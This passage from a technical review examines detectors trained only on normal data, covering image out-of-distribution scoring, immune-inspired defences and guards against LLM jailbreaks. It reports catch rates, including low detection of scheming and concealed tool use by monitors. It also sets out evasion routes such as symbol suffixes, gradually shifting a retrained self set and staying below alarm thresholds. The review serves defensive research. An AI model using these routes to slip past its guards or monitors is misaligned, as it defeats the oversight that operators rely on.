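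The benchmark results partly support this. DINOv2 with MLS uses one of Forte's encoders, but adds a classifier and scores images by the classifier's output. Its AUROC on SSB-Hard was 0.77, compared with 0.95 for Forte. The classifier may not explain the whole gap, because Forte also uses two other encoders and information from the rest of the test images.

A method that answers the wrong question may still be useful. NNGuide, another classifier-based method, reached an AUROC of 0.996 on iNaturalist and flagged only 1.8% of normal images when catching 95% of foreign ones. A good result on images far from the training data does not refute the argument against such methods, because that argument is about what a classifier's features can guarantee.

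Changing the encoder does not entirely remove the difficulty, because Forte also treats distance from the reference images as a sign that an image is foreign. An unusual but normal photograph can still trigger it, although its encoders preserve more of the differences between images than a network trained only to separate a fixed set of categories. The criticism applies more directly to Gupta's V-detector, which selects features by how well they distinguish one class from the others.

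### Adversarial examples and the choice of layer

An adversarial example can lie very close to a normal image in one representation and far from it in another. Suppose an image has 3,072 pixel values, and a feature in a neural network multiplies each value by 1 or −1 and adds the results. An attacker changes every value by 0.01 in the direction that increases the feature. The image moves 0.01 × √3,072 ≈ 0.55 in pixel space, but the feature increases by 0.01 × 3,072 ≈ 31. Random changes of the same size would typically move the feature by about 0.55, because most of them cancel out.

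A detector that uses the feature could easily flag this change, but one that compares images pixel by pixel would probably miss it, since two photographs of the same object usually differ by far more. Later layers are not always better, because a successful attack moves the image towards the wrong class, and at the last layer it may look like an ordinary member of that class. Detection may then require comparing layers, or comparing the classifier's prediction with an independent set of features, as Gupta's system does.

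Another of Gupta's experiments shows how much the representation matters. It used 30,000 clean digits and 10,000 altered ones from each of three attacks. A nearest-neighbour classifier that had to identify clean images and the type of attack reached an F1 score of 0.62 on raw pixels. The same kind of classifier reached 0.98 when it used the differences between each image and versions of it passed through 14 filters, such as blurring. These differences therefore contain the information needed to identify the attacks, but the classifiers learned from labelled attacks, and a detector trained only on normal images might not find it.

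Attackers who adapt to outlier detectors have generally defeated them easily (Wang, Chen and colleagues, *RAILS*, 2021). Tramèr's reduction is another reason to doubt very strong results against fixed attacks.

### Why RAILS is not negative selection

RAILS, the Robust Adversarial Immune-inspired Learning System, is one of the best-known defences of image classifiers based on the immune system. Despite its origin, it does not generate patterns that avoid normal data. It tries to give an altered image its correct label, in four steps:

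1. Sensing. The system can first compare the classifier's answer with those of nearest-neighbour classifiers at its hidden layers. They tend to agree on clean images, so disagreement suggests an attack. Wang and colleagues skip this step in their main experiments.
2. Flocking. For each class, it finds the labelled training images whose features are closest to those of the input. Every class contributes equally, so the wrong class does not start with an advantage.
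3. Affinity maturation. It combines and mutates these examples over several generations, separately within each class, and favours those that are most similar to the input.
4. Consensus. The best examples vote on the label.

RAILS imitates B cells, which multiply and mutate to bind more tightly to a particular microbe. Unlike a negative selection detector, it needs labelled examples of every class and, without its optional first step, returns a label even if the input belongs to none of them.

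Wang and colleagues list negative selection separately, as earlier work based on the innate immune system. This is odd because the T cells that inspired negative selection belong to the adaptive immune system. Another defence, *Artificial Immune System of Secure Face Recognition Against Adversarial Attacks*, also differs from negative selection, since it adapts its processing to the noise in each image.

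Under projected gradient descent, the most damaging attack tested, RAILS was more accurate than the methods it was compared with, by at least 5.6 percentage points on MNIST and 12.5 on SVHN. In a comparison across eight attacks, it labelled 82% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 87% for a classifier trained on adversarial examples. These figures measure how often RAILS gives the right label, so they don't show how many foreign or altered images a negative selection detector would catch.

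## Detectors in front of language models

Most guards for language models learn from labelled examples to recognise harmful prompts. Trust The Typical (T3; Ganguly et al., ICLR 2026) learns from safe prompts alone, applying Forte's neighbour statistics to text instead of images. T3 separates offensive online comments from ordinary instructions very well, but it misses many plainly worded harmful requests.

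### How Trust The Typical works

T3 judges a prompt in four steps:

1. Collect safe prompts. The reference set contains about 40,000 prompts from Alpaca, Dolly and OpenAssistant, three public collections of instructions and questions for AI assistants.
2. Encode the text. Three existing encoders (Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, BGE-M3 and E5-Large-v2) each turn the prompt into an embedding, which T3 scales to length 1.
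3. Compare neighbours. For each encoder, T3 calculates Forte's four statistics: precision, density, recall and coverage.
4. Score the result. A one-class model, fitted to the usual values of these twelve numbers for safe prompts, flags unusual combinations. Ganguly and colleagues tried both a one-class SVM and a Gaussian mixture, which describes the usual values as a set of bell-shaped clusters.

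Like a negative selection program, T3 treats anything outside the normal region as suspicious, but it stores normal examples instead of generating patterns for the space around them. This difference doesn't affect precision because, as with the nearest-neighbour rule, a complete set of ball detectors would flag the same prompts as T3, those outside every reference prompt's ball.

Recall and coverage have no counterpart in negative selection, because they make the verdict on a prompt depend on the other prompts in its batch. As with Forte, only the final fitting is restricted to normal data, because the encoders were probably trained on some harmful text.

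### What the theorems establish

Ganguly and colleagues calculate the averages of the four statistics when safe and test prompts come from the same distribution, then show how some averages change when the distributions differ. Their theorem implies that if a share α of harmful prompts lies outside the region where safe prompts occur, the average precision of harmful prompts approaches 1 − α as the reference set grows. If α is 30%, the average falls to 0.7, which is easy to notice in a large sample. But the other 70% of harmful prompts each have a precision of 1, so precision cannot distinguish any of them from a safe prompt.

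Another result is that when harmful and safe prompts occupy the same region in different proportions, the harmful prompts have lower coverage on average. This also describes a group, while a guard has to judge individual prompts.

Some of the formulas are also incorrect. The first theorem assumes that the precision of safe prompts approaches 1 when the number of neighbours, k, stays fixed. This fails, for example, when k is 1 and the prompts are points on a line. A new safe point has precision 0 if the nearest point on each side is closer to its own neighbour on the far side than to the new point. In the limit, these two events are independent and each has probability ½, so both occur with probability ¼ and the average precision approaches ¾.

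The coverage formula has a similar problem. When k = 1 and the reference and test sets are the same size and come from the same distribution, a prompt's nearest neighbour is equally likely to come from either set, so coverage averages 0.5, but the paper's formula gives 0.63. A corrected formula still peaks when the distributions match, so the general conclusion still holds.

A third result is meant to guarantee detection of attacks that differ from safe prompts only in a small region. Its proof doesn't account for the fact that if safe prompts are relatively rare in one region, they must be relatively common elsewhere, which can offset the loss of coverage. These errors weaken the claim that the theory ensures detection of targeted attacks, but they don't affect how T3 runs, because its one-class model learns the usual values from data.

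### Results by type of prompt

The table compares the two versions of T3 with DuoGuard and PolyGuard, guards trained on both harmful and safe text. Each cell gives the AUROC, then the FPR@95 that Ganguly and colleagues report. The first two sets contain online comments and posts, and the others mainly contain harmful questions and instructions.

| Harmful inputs | T3, Gaussian mixture | T3, one-class SVM | DuoGuard | PolyGuard |
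|---|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval | 0.989 / 2.5% | 0.994 / 2.0% | 0.827 / 75.2% | 0.783 / 53.2% |
| CivilComments | 0.925 / 20.8% | 0.968 / 17.2% | 0.879 / 67.4% | 0.790 / 54.5% |
| AdvBench | 0.968 / 15.8% | 0.958 / 17.3% | 0.824 / 93.3% | 0.867 / 66.5% |
| JailbreakBench | 0.759 / 53.6% | 0.862 / 45.4% | 0.682 / 99.0% | 0.790 / 72.0% |
| HarmBench | 0.758 / 67.0% | 0.810 / 58.5% | 0.801 / 95.5% | 0.860 / 64.5% |
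| MaliciousInstruct | 0.828 / 59.0% | 0.759 / 68.0% | 0.775 / 100% | 0.850 / 78.0% |
| BeaverTails | 0.728 / 78.5% | 0.608 / 87.6% | 0.853 / 80.6% | 0.807 / 72.7% |
| XSTest | 0.679 / 81.4% | 0.580 / 87.6% | 0.842 / 78.1% | 0.801 / 87.1% |

T3 does best on comments and on AdvBench, a list of direct harmful instructions. On XSTest, whose harmful questions resemble harmless ones, its SVM version is only slightly better than guessing. DuoGuard and PolyGuard have a much higher AUROC on XSTest and BeaverTails, although they also make many errors.

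The paper overstates T3's lead on comments. It compares T3's 2.0% on OffensEval with 75.2% for "the best baseline", DuoGuard, but the moderation service Perspective API scored 51.7% in the same test. Perspective scored 10.7% against T3's 3.5% on Davidson, another set of offensive posts, and it beat T3 on CivilComments, with 14.1% against 17.2%.

Performance also depends on the choice of encoders. When Ganguly and colleagues repeated the comment tests with larger encoders, the SVM version's FPR@95 on OffensEval rose from 2.0% to about 40%.

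### Which error the figures measure

Some of the FPR@95 figures that Ganguly and colleagues report can only be the share of harmful prompts that pass when T3 accepts 95% of safe ones, which is the reverse of the definition they state.

The test on OR-Bench used 1,500 safe prompts that sound alarming and 600 harmful ones. The reported 22.17% matches 133 out of 600, and no whole number out of 1,500 gives this percentage. In a smaller test with 250 safe prompts and 46 jailbreaks, the reported 4.35% matches 2 out of 46. The 15.77% reported for AdvBench matches 82 of its 520 requests.

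If the other results follow the same pattern, T3 misses about 16% of AdvBench and more than 80% of XSTest while flagging 5% of safe prompts. The AUROC figures and the ranking of the benchmarks stay the same under either interpretation.

### How much depends on the rest of the batch

Recall and coverage account for much of T3's accuracy. In tests on toxic text, the full system had an FPR@95 of 0.1% to 1.6%. When Ganguly and colleagues removed recall and coverage, the FPR@95 rose to between 21% and 35%.

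As with Forte's house numbers, recall and coverage work best when a batch contains many similar anomalies, but a harmful prompt may arrive alone among ordinary questions. The figures without these two statistics are therefore probably a better guide to isolated attacks, although the study did not test this directly.

The expected recall of a safe prompt also depends on the batch size n, since it equals k/n. With k = 5, it is 0.0005 in a batch of 10,000 and 0.05 in a batch of 100, so a guard fitted to large batches would need recalibration before use on small ones.

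Some simpler detectors do worse than chance on plain harmful requests. Ganguly and colleagues also tested Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an embedding lies from the average safe prompt, adjusted for how much safe prompts vary in each direction. Its AUROC was 0.27 on AdvBench, 0.25 on BeaverTails and 0.23 on XSTest, so harmful requests looked more typical than safe prompts in about three quarters of comparisons. A nearest-neighbour detector also scored below 0.5 on all three sets.

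These results contradict the assumption that harmful prompts must deviate from typical language, at least in the embedding used. T3's good result on AdvBench therefore cannot be simply because AdvBench requests are far from safe prompts. AdvBench contains many similar instructions, so T3 may detect them by their similarity to one another, through recall and coverage. This would not help it detect a single such request on its own.

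### Harm or genre?

The toxicity tests take all their safe examples from collections of instructions to an assistant, while the harmful examples are mostly posts, comments and other web text. A detector could therefore do very well by telling instructions from tweets, without learning anything about harm. Measuring how often T3 flags harmless tweets and comments would check for this directly, but these tests don't include that control.

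Other experiments by Ganguly and colleagues control for genre to varying degrees:

- In HH-RLHF, a set of conversations with an AI assistant, they used responses that people preferred as normal and rejected ones as harmful. Every method scored an AUROC of about 0.5. This is a very strict control, because the paired responses often differ by only a few words and some preferred ones contain profanity.
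- For OR-Bench, they refitted T3 to 3,500 safe but alarming prompts, then tested it on similar safe prompts and on harmful ones. T3 reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.93. It can therefore do more than separate comments from instructions, at least when its reference set contains difficult safe prompts.
- HILL rewrites harmful requests as questions from a student. T3 reached an AUROC of 0.98 on 46 such prompts, but the normal examples were ordinary Dolly instructions. Without harmless questions written in the same style, the test cannot show whether T3 detected harm or the student framing.
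- WildGuardMix contains harmful prompts and harmless ones with adversarial wording. T3 reached an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.90, but the test counted both kinds as anomalies and took its normal examples from the usual instruction collections.

The appendix lists HH-RLHF as a fourth source of safe prompts for the main reference set, even though the paper attributes T3's failure on HH-RLHF to toxic content in that data set.

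Studies of other detectors have found similar effects. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) detects jailbreaks from changes in a model's uncertainty between layers. Its detector separated jailbreaks from safe prompts less well when the safe prompts came from JailbreakBench instead of UltraChat, a collection of routine requests. One of the safe JailbreakBench examples requests an email asking a user for their login credentials, which is close to a request for help with phishing. *False Sense of Security* (2025) examines classifiers trained on activations from both safe and malicious prompts. It warns that the near-perfect accuracy reported in earlier studies may overstate how well these classifiers work, because those studies mainly tested them on data like their training data.

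Genre probably explains a substantial part of T3's success on comments, but no experiment measures how much. Genre may also explain its results in other languages. The SVM version's AUROC stayed between 0.977 and 0.982 on toxic text in 14 languages, which Ganguly and colleagues attribute to a signature of harm that does not depend on language. A detector that found all text of that genre unusual, toxic or not, could produce the same result.

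### Adding anomaly detection to a trained guard

In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested whether anomaly detectors can catch failures that a trained guard has never seen. Existing guards have learned from many known failures, so the team trained their own guard on 85,164 labelled conversations that excluded seven kinds of failure. Those seven kinds became the test sets of their benchmark, MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution).

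They added two anomaly detectors to the guard, both fitted to safe conversations. One uses perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. The other uses the Mahalanobis distance of the guard's own activations. The combined score is a weighted sum. They chose the weight without looking at the unseen failures, using the largest one that did not reduce detection of familiar unsafe conversations.

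The table shows the share of failures caught by a guard based on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. The threshold allows false alarms on 1% of familiar safe conversations.

| Unseen failure | Guard alone | Guard with both detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 70.0% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 51.4% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 59.9% |
| Attempts to control the user | 82.7% | 89.7% |
| Lying about missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 0.7% |
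| Concealing tool use | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.6% |

The average over these seven sets rises from 31% to 39%. The paper reports a rise from 38.8% to 45.7%, but its average also includes unsafe conversations of the familiar kind. In another model family, the best 1.5-billion-parameter combination matched or beat a 32-billion-parameter guard without anomaly detection.

The detectors helped most with jailbreaks and hardly at all with deception about tools. Feng and colleagues explain that perplexity averages over the whole conversation, so a false statement about a failed function call has little effect if most of the text is ordinary. Mahalanobis distance alone did somewhat better, raising detection of concealed tool use from 2.8% to 8.5%.

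MOOD also tests harmless text in another language, which T3's language tests did not. Feng and colleagues translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili. The guard alone flagged none of them, but it flagged 10.9% when combined with perplexity and 98.4% when combined with Mahalanobis distance. After they added 20 safe Swahili examples to the Mahalanobis detector's reference data, it flagged 7.6% and caught as many failures as before. This shows how easily a detector can flag harmless text because its language is unfamiliar, though T3 uses different features and may not do the same.

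*PROOD* (Tint, 2025) examines both the prompt and the model's response. This can help when a harmless-looking prompt leads to dangerous instructions, but the model must produce at least part of the response before PROOD can check it. On three benchmarks, including OR-Bench and AdvBench, PROOD improved the F1 score by up to 6.3 points, from 0.871 to 0.934. It generates synthetic data to distinguish several classes, so it probably relies on a description of the unwanted classes as well as on safe examples.

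When Ganguly and colleagues added a language model's safety analysis to each OR-Bench prompt, the AUROC of the Gaussian mixture version fell from 0.91 to 0.86. They suggest that the analysis made borderline safe prompts look harmful.

### Detectors that examine activations

Some detectors use the internal activations of the model they protect. *Hiding in Plain Text* (2026) introduces FrameShield, which focuses on a prompt's framing, meaning how it presents its goal. A separate component extracts the framing from the activations. FrameShield fits a lower-dimensional subspace to the framing of about 1,200 benign prompts and measures how much of a new prompt's framing lies outside it. The whole system learns from normal data alone only if the component that extracts the framing does too.

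This distinction matters for Manifold Trajectory Kinetics (MTK), which *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) proposes. MTK's final stage is an isolation forest fitted to benign data. But Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond AUROC* that the features come from comparisons with 800 benign and 800 malicious prompts, called anchors.

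At each layer, MTK finds the k benign anchors nearest to the new prompt and averages their ranks among all the anchors:

rank = (k + 1)/2 + (1/k) Σ mⱼ

Here mⱼ is the number of malicious anchors closer than the j-th nearest benign one. With k = 3 and no malicious anchors nearby, the rank is 2. If the three values of mⱼ are 0, 1 and 4, the rank rises to 2 + 5/3, or about 3.7. The isolation forest flags prompts whose ranks change unusually across the layers.

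Tehabsim and colleagues tested MTK on four language models and twelve families of jailbreak. They first set its threshold to flag 5% of Dolly instructions. On ToxicChat, a collection of real user prompts, the same threshold flagged 12% to 27% of benign prompts. After they reset the threshold using ToxicChat, MTK caught on average 55% to 74% of jailbreaks, depending on the model. With a 1% target for false alarms, that range fell to 13% to 37%.

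Detection varies widely between attacks, which the averages don't show. SAA attacks combine a fixed template with a string of symbols at the end. On Llama-3, MTK had an AUROC of 0.918 against them but caught only 0.2% of them. Most of these prompts scored higher than typical benign prompts but just below the threshold. On Llama-2, raising the actual false-alarm rate from 5.4% to 7.6% increased detection from 11% to 100%.

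The string of symbols made SAA prompts harder for MTK to detect. In a separate test with 850 different harmful requests, MTK caught 0.7% with the string and 97% without it on Llama-3. Windowed perplexity, a simpler detector that looks for unpredictable stretches of text, handled the string much better. It caught every SAA prompt on three models and 25% on the fourth, but it did badly on fluent attacks and caught only 12% to 25% on average across all twelve families.

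Changing the malicious anchors changed which attacks MTK caught. When Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of them with SAA-like prompts, SAA detection on Llama-3 rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other families fell from 79% to 73%. On Mistral, the same change reduced SAA detection from 44% to 32% and average detection of the other families from 47% to 10%. MTK therefore depends partly on known attacks, even though its isolation forest is trained only on benign data.

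The results also depended on the random seed. Among about 50 seeds, the ones in MTK's published configuration gave the highest average AUROC on three models and the second highest on the fourth. None of these tests involved an attacker who had adapted to MTK.

*Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) trains a classifier on activations from both benign and jailbreak prompts. Such a classifier may work well on attacks similar to those in its training data, but it is not a detector trained only on normal inputs.

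### Defences with an immune memory

Other jailbreak defences are modelled on a different part of the immune system. Methods with an "immune memory" store features of jailbreaks they have detected and compare new prompts with those features. Test-time immunization uses attacks detected during use to update the guard or the language model.

These methods imitate what the immune system learns from an infection, whereas negative selection imitates the removal of self-reactive cells before any infection. They work more like a virus scanner that adds new signatures automatically. Something else must detect the first attack of a new kind before the memory can store it. A negative selection detector could detect that first attack, but the memory would still be a separate mechanism. Storing a safe prompt as an attack by mistake could also cause more false alarms on similar prompts.

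### Evidence by type of prompt

The following table lists detectors fitted only to normal data separately from MTK, which also uses malicious anchors. The percentages for perplexity and MTK are catch rates on the four language models, with thresholds set to flag 5% of benign ToxicChat prompts.

| Type of input | Evidence from normal-only detectors | Evidence from MTK |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish suffixes | Strong for perplexity on SAA: 100% on three models, 25% on the fourth | Inconsistent: 0.2% to 100% on SAA, 43% to 95% on another suffix attack |
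| Encodings, such as Base64 | No separate test | No separate test; 3% to 75% on requests translated into Zulu |
| Role-play | No separate test; T3 had an AUROC of 0.98 on 46 requests posing as students' questions | Indirect: 73% to 96% on jailbreaks collected from the internet, some of which use role-play |
| Plainly worded harmful requests | Mixed for T3: AUROC of 0.96 to 0.97 on AdvBench, but 0.58 to 0.86 on the five other sets of requests | No separate test |
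| Requests split over several turns | No separate test | No separate test; 12% to 86% when a single prompt contained all the pieces |

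## False alarms and change in deployed systems

Benchmarks contain many harmful inputs, but almost everything a deployed detector receives is harmless. A false-alarm rate that looks small in a test can therefore produce far more false alarms than true ones.

### What a false-alarm rate means in use

Suppose a chatbot receives a million prompts, of which one in 10,000 is harmful. A detector that catches 95% of the 100 harmful prompts raises 95 true alarms. If it also flags 2% of the harmless prompts, it raises about 20,000 false alarms, and about one flagged prompt in 210 is harmful. If it flags 45% of them, it raises about 450,000 false alarms, and about one flagged prompt in 4,700 is harmful. Ganguly and colleagues report the 2% rate on OffensEval and the 45% rate on JailbreakBench for the SVM version of T3.

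As the previous section explained, these figures may be the share of harmful prompts that T3 misses when it flags 5% of harmless ones. In that case, T3 would raise about 50,000 false alarms whichever kind of attack it faced. It would catch 98 of the 100 harmful prompts if they resembled those in OffensEval, but only 55 if they resembled those in JailbreakBench.

In general, if a share π of inputs is harmful, and the detector catches a share d of these and flags a share f of the harmless ones, then:

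share of alarms that are real = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

When attacks are rare (π is tiny), the false-alarm rate f matters much more than the catch rate d. In the example with a 2% false-alarm rate, raising the catch rate from 95% to 100% adds five true alarms, while halving the false-alarm rate removes 10,000 false ones. For half of all alarms to be real at the 95% catch rate, the detector could flag only about one in 10,500 harmless prompts.

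Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this formula to a small computer network that produces a million log records a day, about 20 of them from intrusions. Even if a detector catches every intrusion, only about two thirds of its alarms are real when it flags one in 100,000 harmless records, and only about 2% are real when it flags one in 1,000. Axelsson expected that operators would soon learn to ignore such a system. The numbers in this example are assumptions that Axelsson considered plausible.

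Users would also notice the false alarms. At a 2% false-alarm rate, someone who sends 20 harmless prompts a day has a 33% chance of triggering at least one, if the errors are independent. In practice, false alarms from a detector trained only on normal inputs would probably be concentrated among people who write in an unusual language or about unusual subjects.

### What a flag can trigger

How many false alarms a service can tolerate depends on what it does with a flagged prompt. The table uses the same million prompts and a catch rate of 95%.

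| Harmless prompts flagged | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 500 | 16% |
| 2% | 20,000 | 0.5% |
| 10% | 100,000 | 0.1% |
| 45% | 450,000 | 0.02% |

Automatic refusal is reasonable only at rates like the one in the first row. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe a guard developed at Anthropic that flagged 0.05% of real traffic in a shadow deployment, where it judged live exchanges without affecting users. An earlier version refused 0.38%, which they say limited its usefulness. Both were trained on labelled examples. They focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and a guard against every kind of harm would probably flag more.

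A flag can instead trigger a second check. In another system that Cunningham and colleagues tested, a small classifier examines all traffic and sends about 10% of it to a larger one, which decides whether to refuse. The small classifier costs about a third as much to run, so the total cost is about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times that of running the large one on everything. Even if the small classifier flagged 45% of traffic, the total would be about 0.78 times the cost of running the large one on everything.

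A detector trained only on normal inputs could screen prompts first and pass the ones it flags to a second check. Suppose the detector flags 2% of harmless prompts, and the second check catches 95% of the harmful prompts it receives and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. This leaves about 90 true alarms and 200 false ones. The real result would probably be worse, because the harmless prompts that reach the second check are the unusual ones.

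The second check also has to recognise new attacks. A classifier trained on known attacks may let through the prompts that the anomaly detector was meant to catch. Ganguly and colleagues suggest following T3 with a method that reasons about the user's intent in borderline cases.

Logging tolerates the most false alarms, but people cannot read every entry. At one minute each, reviewing 20,000 flags takes 333 hours, and reviewing 450,000 takes 7,500 hours. An operator could look only at accounts with many flags or at groups of similar prompts. This may reveal an organised attack, but it does not stop the model from answering the first harmful prompt.

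### The LISYS network monitor

LISYS, the network monitor from earlier sections, is the most thoroughly studied attempt to keep false alarms low in a negative selection system. In *Architecture for an Artificial Immune System*, Hofmeyr and Forrest tested it on traffic from 50 computers at the University of New Mexico. They recorded 2.3 million connections over 50 days, then removed noisy sources such as traffic to web servers, which have no stable pattern because they constantly communicate with new computers. This left 1.5 million connections, of which only 3,900 were distinct.

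They also built a prototype that ran on live traffic, but their published results come from simulations based on the recordings. Each simulated computer had 100 detectors, which went through the following stages:

1. Training. The program compares a new random detector with all traffic for four days and deletes it if it matches anything.
2. Counting. A surviving detector raises an alarm only when its count of matches reaches ten, the activation threshold. The count falls by about one a day, so occasional matches rarely add up to an alarm.
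3. Confirmation. A human operator has one day to confirm that the alarm is real. This imitates the second signal that a T cell needs before it attacks. Without confirmation, the program deletes the detector.
4. Replacement. A confirmed detector can become a long-lived "memory" detector, which needs only one match to raise an alarm. The others die at random, after 14 days on average, and new ones replace them.

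LISYS detected all seven recorded intrusions, most of which were probes for weaknesses. It raised 1.76 false alarms a day, or about one per 14,000 connections at 25,000 connections a day.

Hofmeyr and Forrest also found that raising the activation threshold from one to ten reduced false alarms almost tenfold, and that the second signal reduced them by a factor of three. Shortening the training period from four days to half a day raised false alarms from 1.7 to 15 a day.

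An attacker can stay below the activation threshold by making few connections or spreading them out. The second signal depends on an operator confirming the alarm, and an unconfirmed alarm counts as false. If the operator is too busy to confirm a real attack, the system loses the detector that found it.

The simulation was also easier than real use. Hofmeyr and Forrest extended the recordings by drawing normal connections at random, at their original frequencies, so the mix of normal traffic never changed. Glickman and colleagues point out that this also removed the traffic's temporal patterns.

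Balthrop and colleagues re-examined a simplified LISYS, without the second signal or memory detectors, on two weeks of traffic from six computers in November 2001. False alarms fell roughly in proportion to the increase in the training period, and a threshold of ten again worked well. The system clearly detected a denial-of-service attack, an attack on a file server and a large port scan, but it detected nothing during the first half of another series of scans. They cite an informal survey suggesting that even a perfect monitor of this type would detect at most about 40% of common kinds of attack, because it monitors only the start of each connection.

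Glickman and colleagues then tested the full system on 62 days of traffic from 17 machines, in its original order. They lengthened the training period to 20 days and raised the activation threshold to 100. The system raised 4.1 false alarms a day, or about one per 1,600 packets, which is nearly nine times the rate in the earlier simulation. False alarms sometimes came in clusters, which makes an activation threshold less effective.

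Detection varied greatly between attacks. LISYS flagged at least one packet of a denial-of-service attack in 119 of 120 runs, but it detected an attack on the firewall in only one run. The firewall attack had just 12 packets, probably too few to reach the threshold. Glickman and colleagues chose their settings partly by looking at results on the same data, so LISYS could perform worse on new traffic.

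Such low false-alarm rates would be harder to achieve for a chatbot. In Hofmeyr and Forrest's data, each distinct connection occurred about 385 times on average, whereas people rarely send exactly the same prompt. A public chatbot is more like the web servers that Hofmeyr and Forrest excluded, since it constantly receives messages from new users.

### When normal inputs change

Normal inputs change whenever a service attracts new users, adds a language or launches a product. Machine learning researchers call this concept drift. If a new group of users sends 1% of a million prompts and the detector flags all of those prompts, it raises 10,000 more false alarms.

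A few new examples can sometimes fix this, as 20 safe Swahili conversations largely did in the MOOD tests. But the researchers knew exactly which examples were missing. A company that launches a Swahili service can prepare in the same way, but it may not anticipate the questions that follow a sudden news event.

LISYS adapts by continually replacing its detectors with ones trained on recent traffic. When Glickman and colleagues froze the detectors after 30 days of training, there were more false alarms than in the full system with the same training period. But recent traffic often omits rare normal events. A task that runs once a month has only about a 13% chance of falling within a given four-day training period, so most new detectors that match it will survive training.

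*JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) reports that a fixed classifier trained on known attacks also becomes ineffective eventually, because jailbreaks change. It proposes retraining the classifier periodically on its own high-confidence labels, which works if new attacks resemble old ones. A separate monitor looks for radically new attacks but is less accurate on familiar ones. A detector trained only on normal inputs doesn't need examples of each new attack, but it depends more heavily on up-to-date data on normal use.

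### Attacks in the self set

Retraining on recent traffic can make a detection system treat an attack as normal. This happened on a small scale in the test by Balthrop and colleagues. While LISYS was missing the first half of the scans, it deleted some new detectors because they matched the attack. It still detected the second half without them.

An attacker could exploit this. With Hofmeyr and Forrest's settings, a forbidden connection that the attacker repeats every two days will appear in every four-day training period, so the program will delete every new detector that matches it. Existing detectors last 14 days on average, so only about 5% of them remain after six weeks. Meanwhile, they match the connection too rarely to reach the activation threshold.

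An attacker can gradually shift a detector that is retrained only on inputs it accepted. Suppose a nearest-neighbour detector accepts anything within distance 1 of a stored prompt, and an attack lies at distance 5. The attacker can submit prompts at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4 in a line towards the attack, waiting each time for the service to store the latest one. The attack is then within distance 1 of a stored prompt, so the detector accepts it. The same policy keeps out legitimate new inputs, since the detector flags them and they never enter the self set. Someone has to review at least some of the flagged inputs and add the harmless ones.

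Accidental contamination is less serious. If one prompt in 10,000 is harmful, a random sample of 40,000 contains about four harmful ones. A one-class SVM can tolerate a few such examples, but T3 applies it only to the neighbour statistics. A harmful prompt in the reference set still makes similar prompts look normal, because it gives them a close neighbour.

The method in *Negative Selection Algorithm for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* tolerates some attacks in its training data, because an isolated attack still has empty space around it. An attacker who submits many similar prompts could fill that space, so that each prompt looks normal because the others are near it.

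### Guards that developers describe

The guards that Anthropic describes in its papers learn from harmful examples. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) presents one classifier for prompts and another for responses. Both learn from large collections of harmless text and from synthetic texts based on a "constitution", a written description of harmful and permissible content. When developers learn of a new threat, they can change the constitution and generate new training data.

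The 2026 system evaluates responses in the context of their prompts. It screens all traffic with a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes little compute because it uses the main model's activations. It sends suspicious exchanges to a combination of the probe and a separate language model. Both components were trained on exchanges labelled harmful or harmless, so neither is a normal-only detector. However, Cunningham and colleagues did use ordinary conversations to set thresholds for several of their test systems, choosing values that flagged 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

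The evidence about other companies is second-hand. In *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025) describe OpenAI's Moderation API, Azure Content Safety and Amazon Bedrock Guardrails as pre-trained classifiers that compare a risk score with a threshold. They work for Enkrypt AI, which sells a competing product. They argue that any guard that blocks more harmful content must also block more useful content or respond more slowly.

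Speed is probably not the main obstacle to using a normal-only guard. Ganguly and colleagues built T3 into vLLM, a program for running language models, and checked the generated text every 20 tokens. On an Nvidia H200 processor, this added 1.5% overhead for 500 prompts and 6% for 5,000. The overhead is small because T3 computes its embeddings while the model is still generating text. When T3 checked finished responses instead, batches of up to 64 took 60 to 155 milliseconds.

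Nobody appears to have published results from a normal-only guard on live chatbot traffic. T3's accuracy figures come from benchmarks, and the vLLM test measured speed. A shadow deployment could show how often such a guard flags ordinary users, but not directly how many attacks it misses, because the number of attacks in the traffic is unknown.
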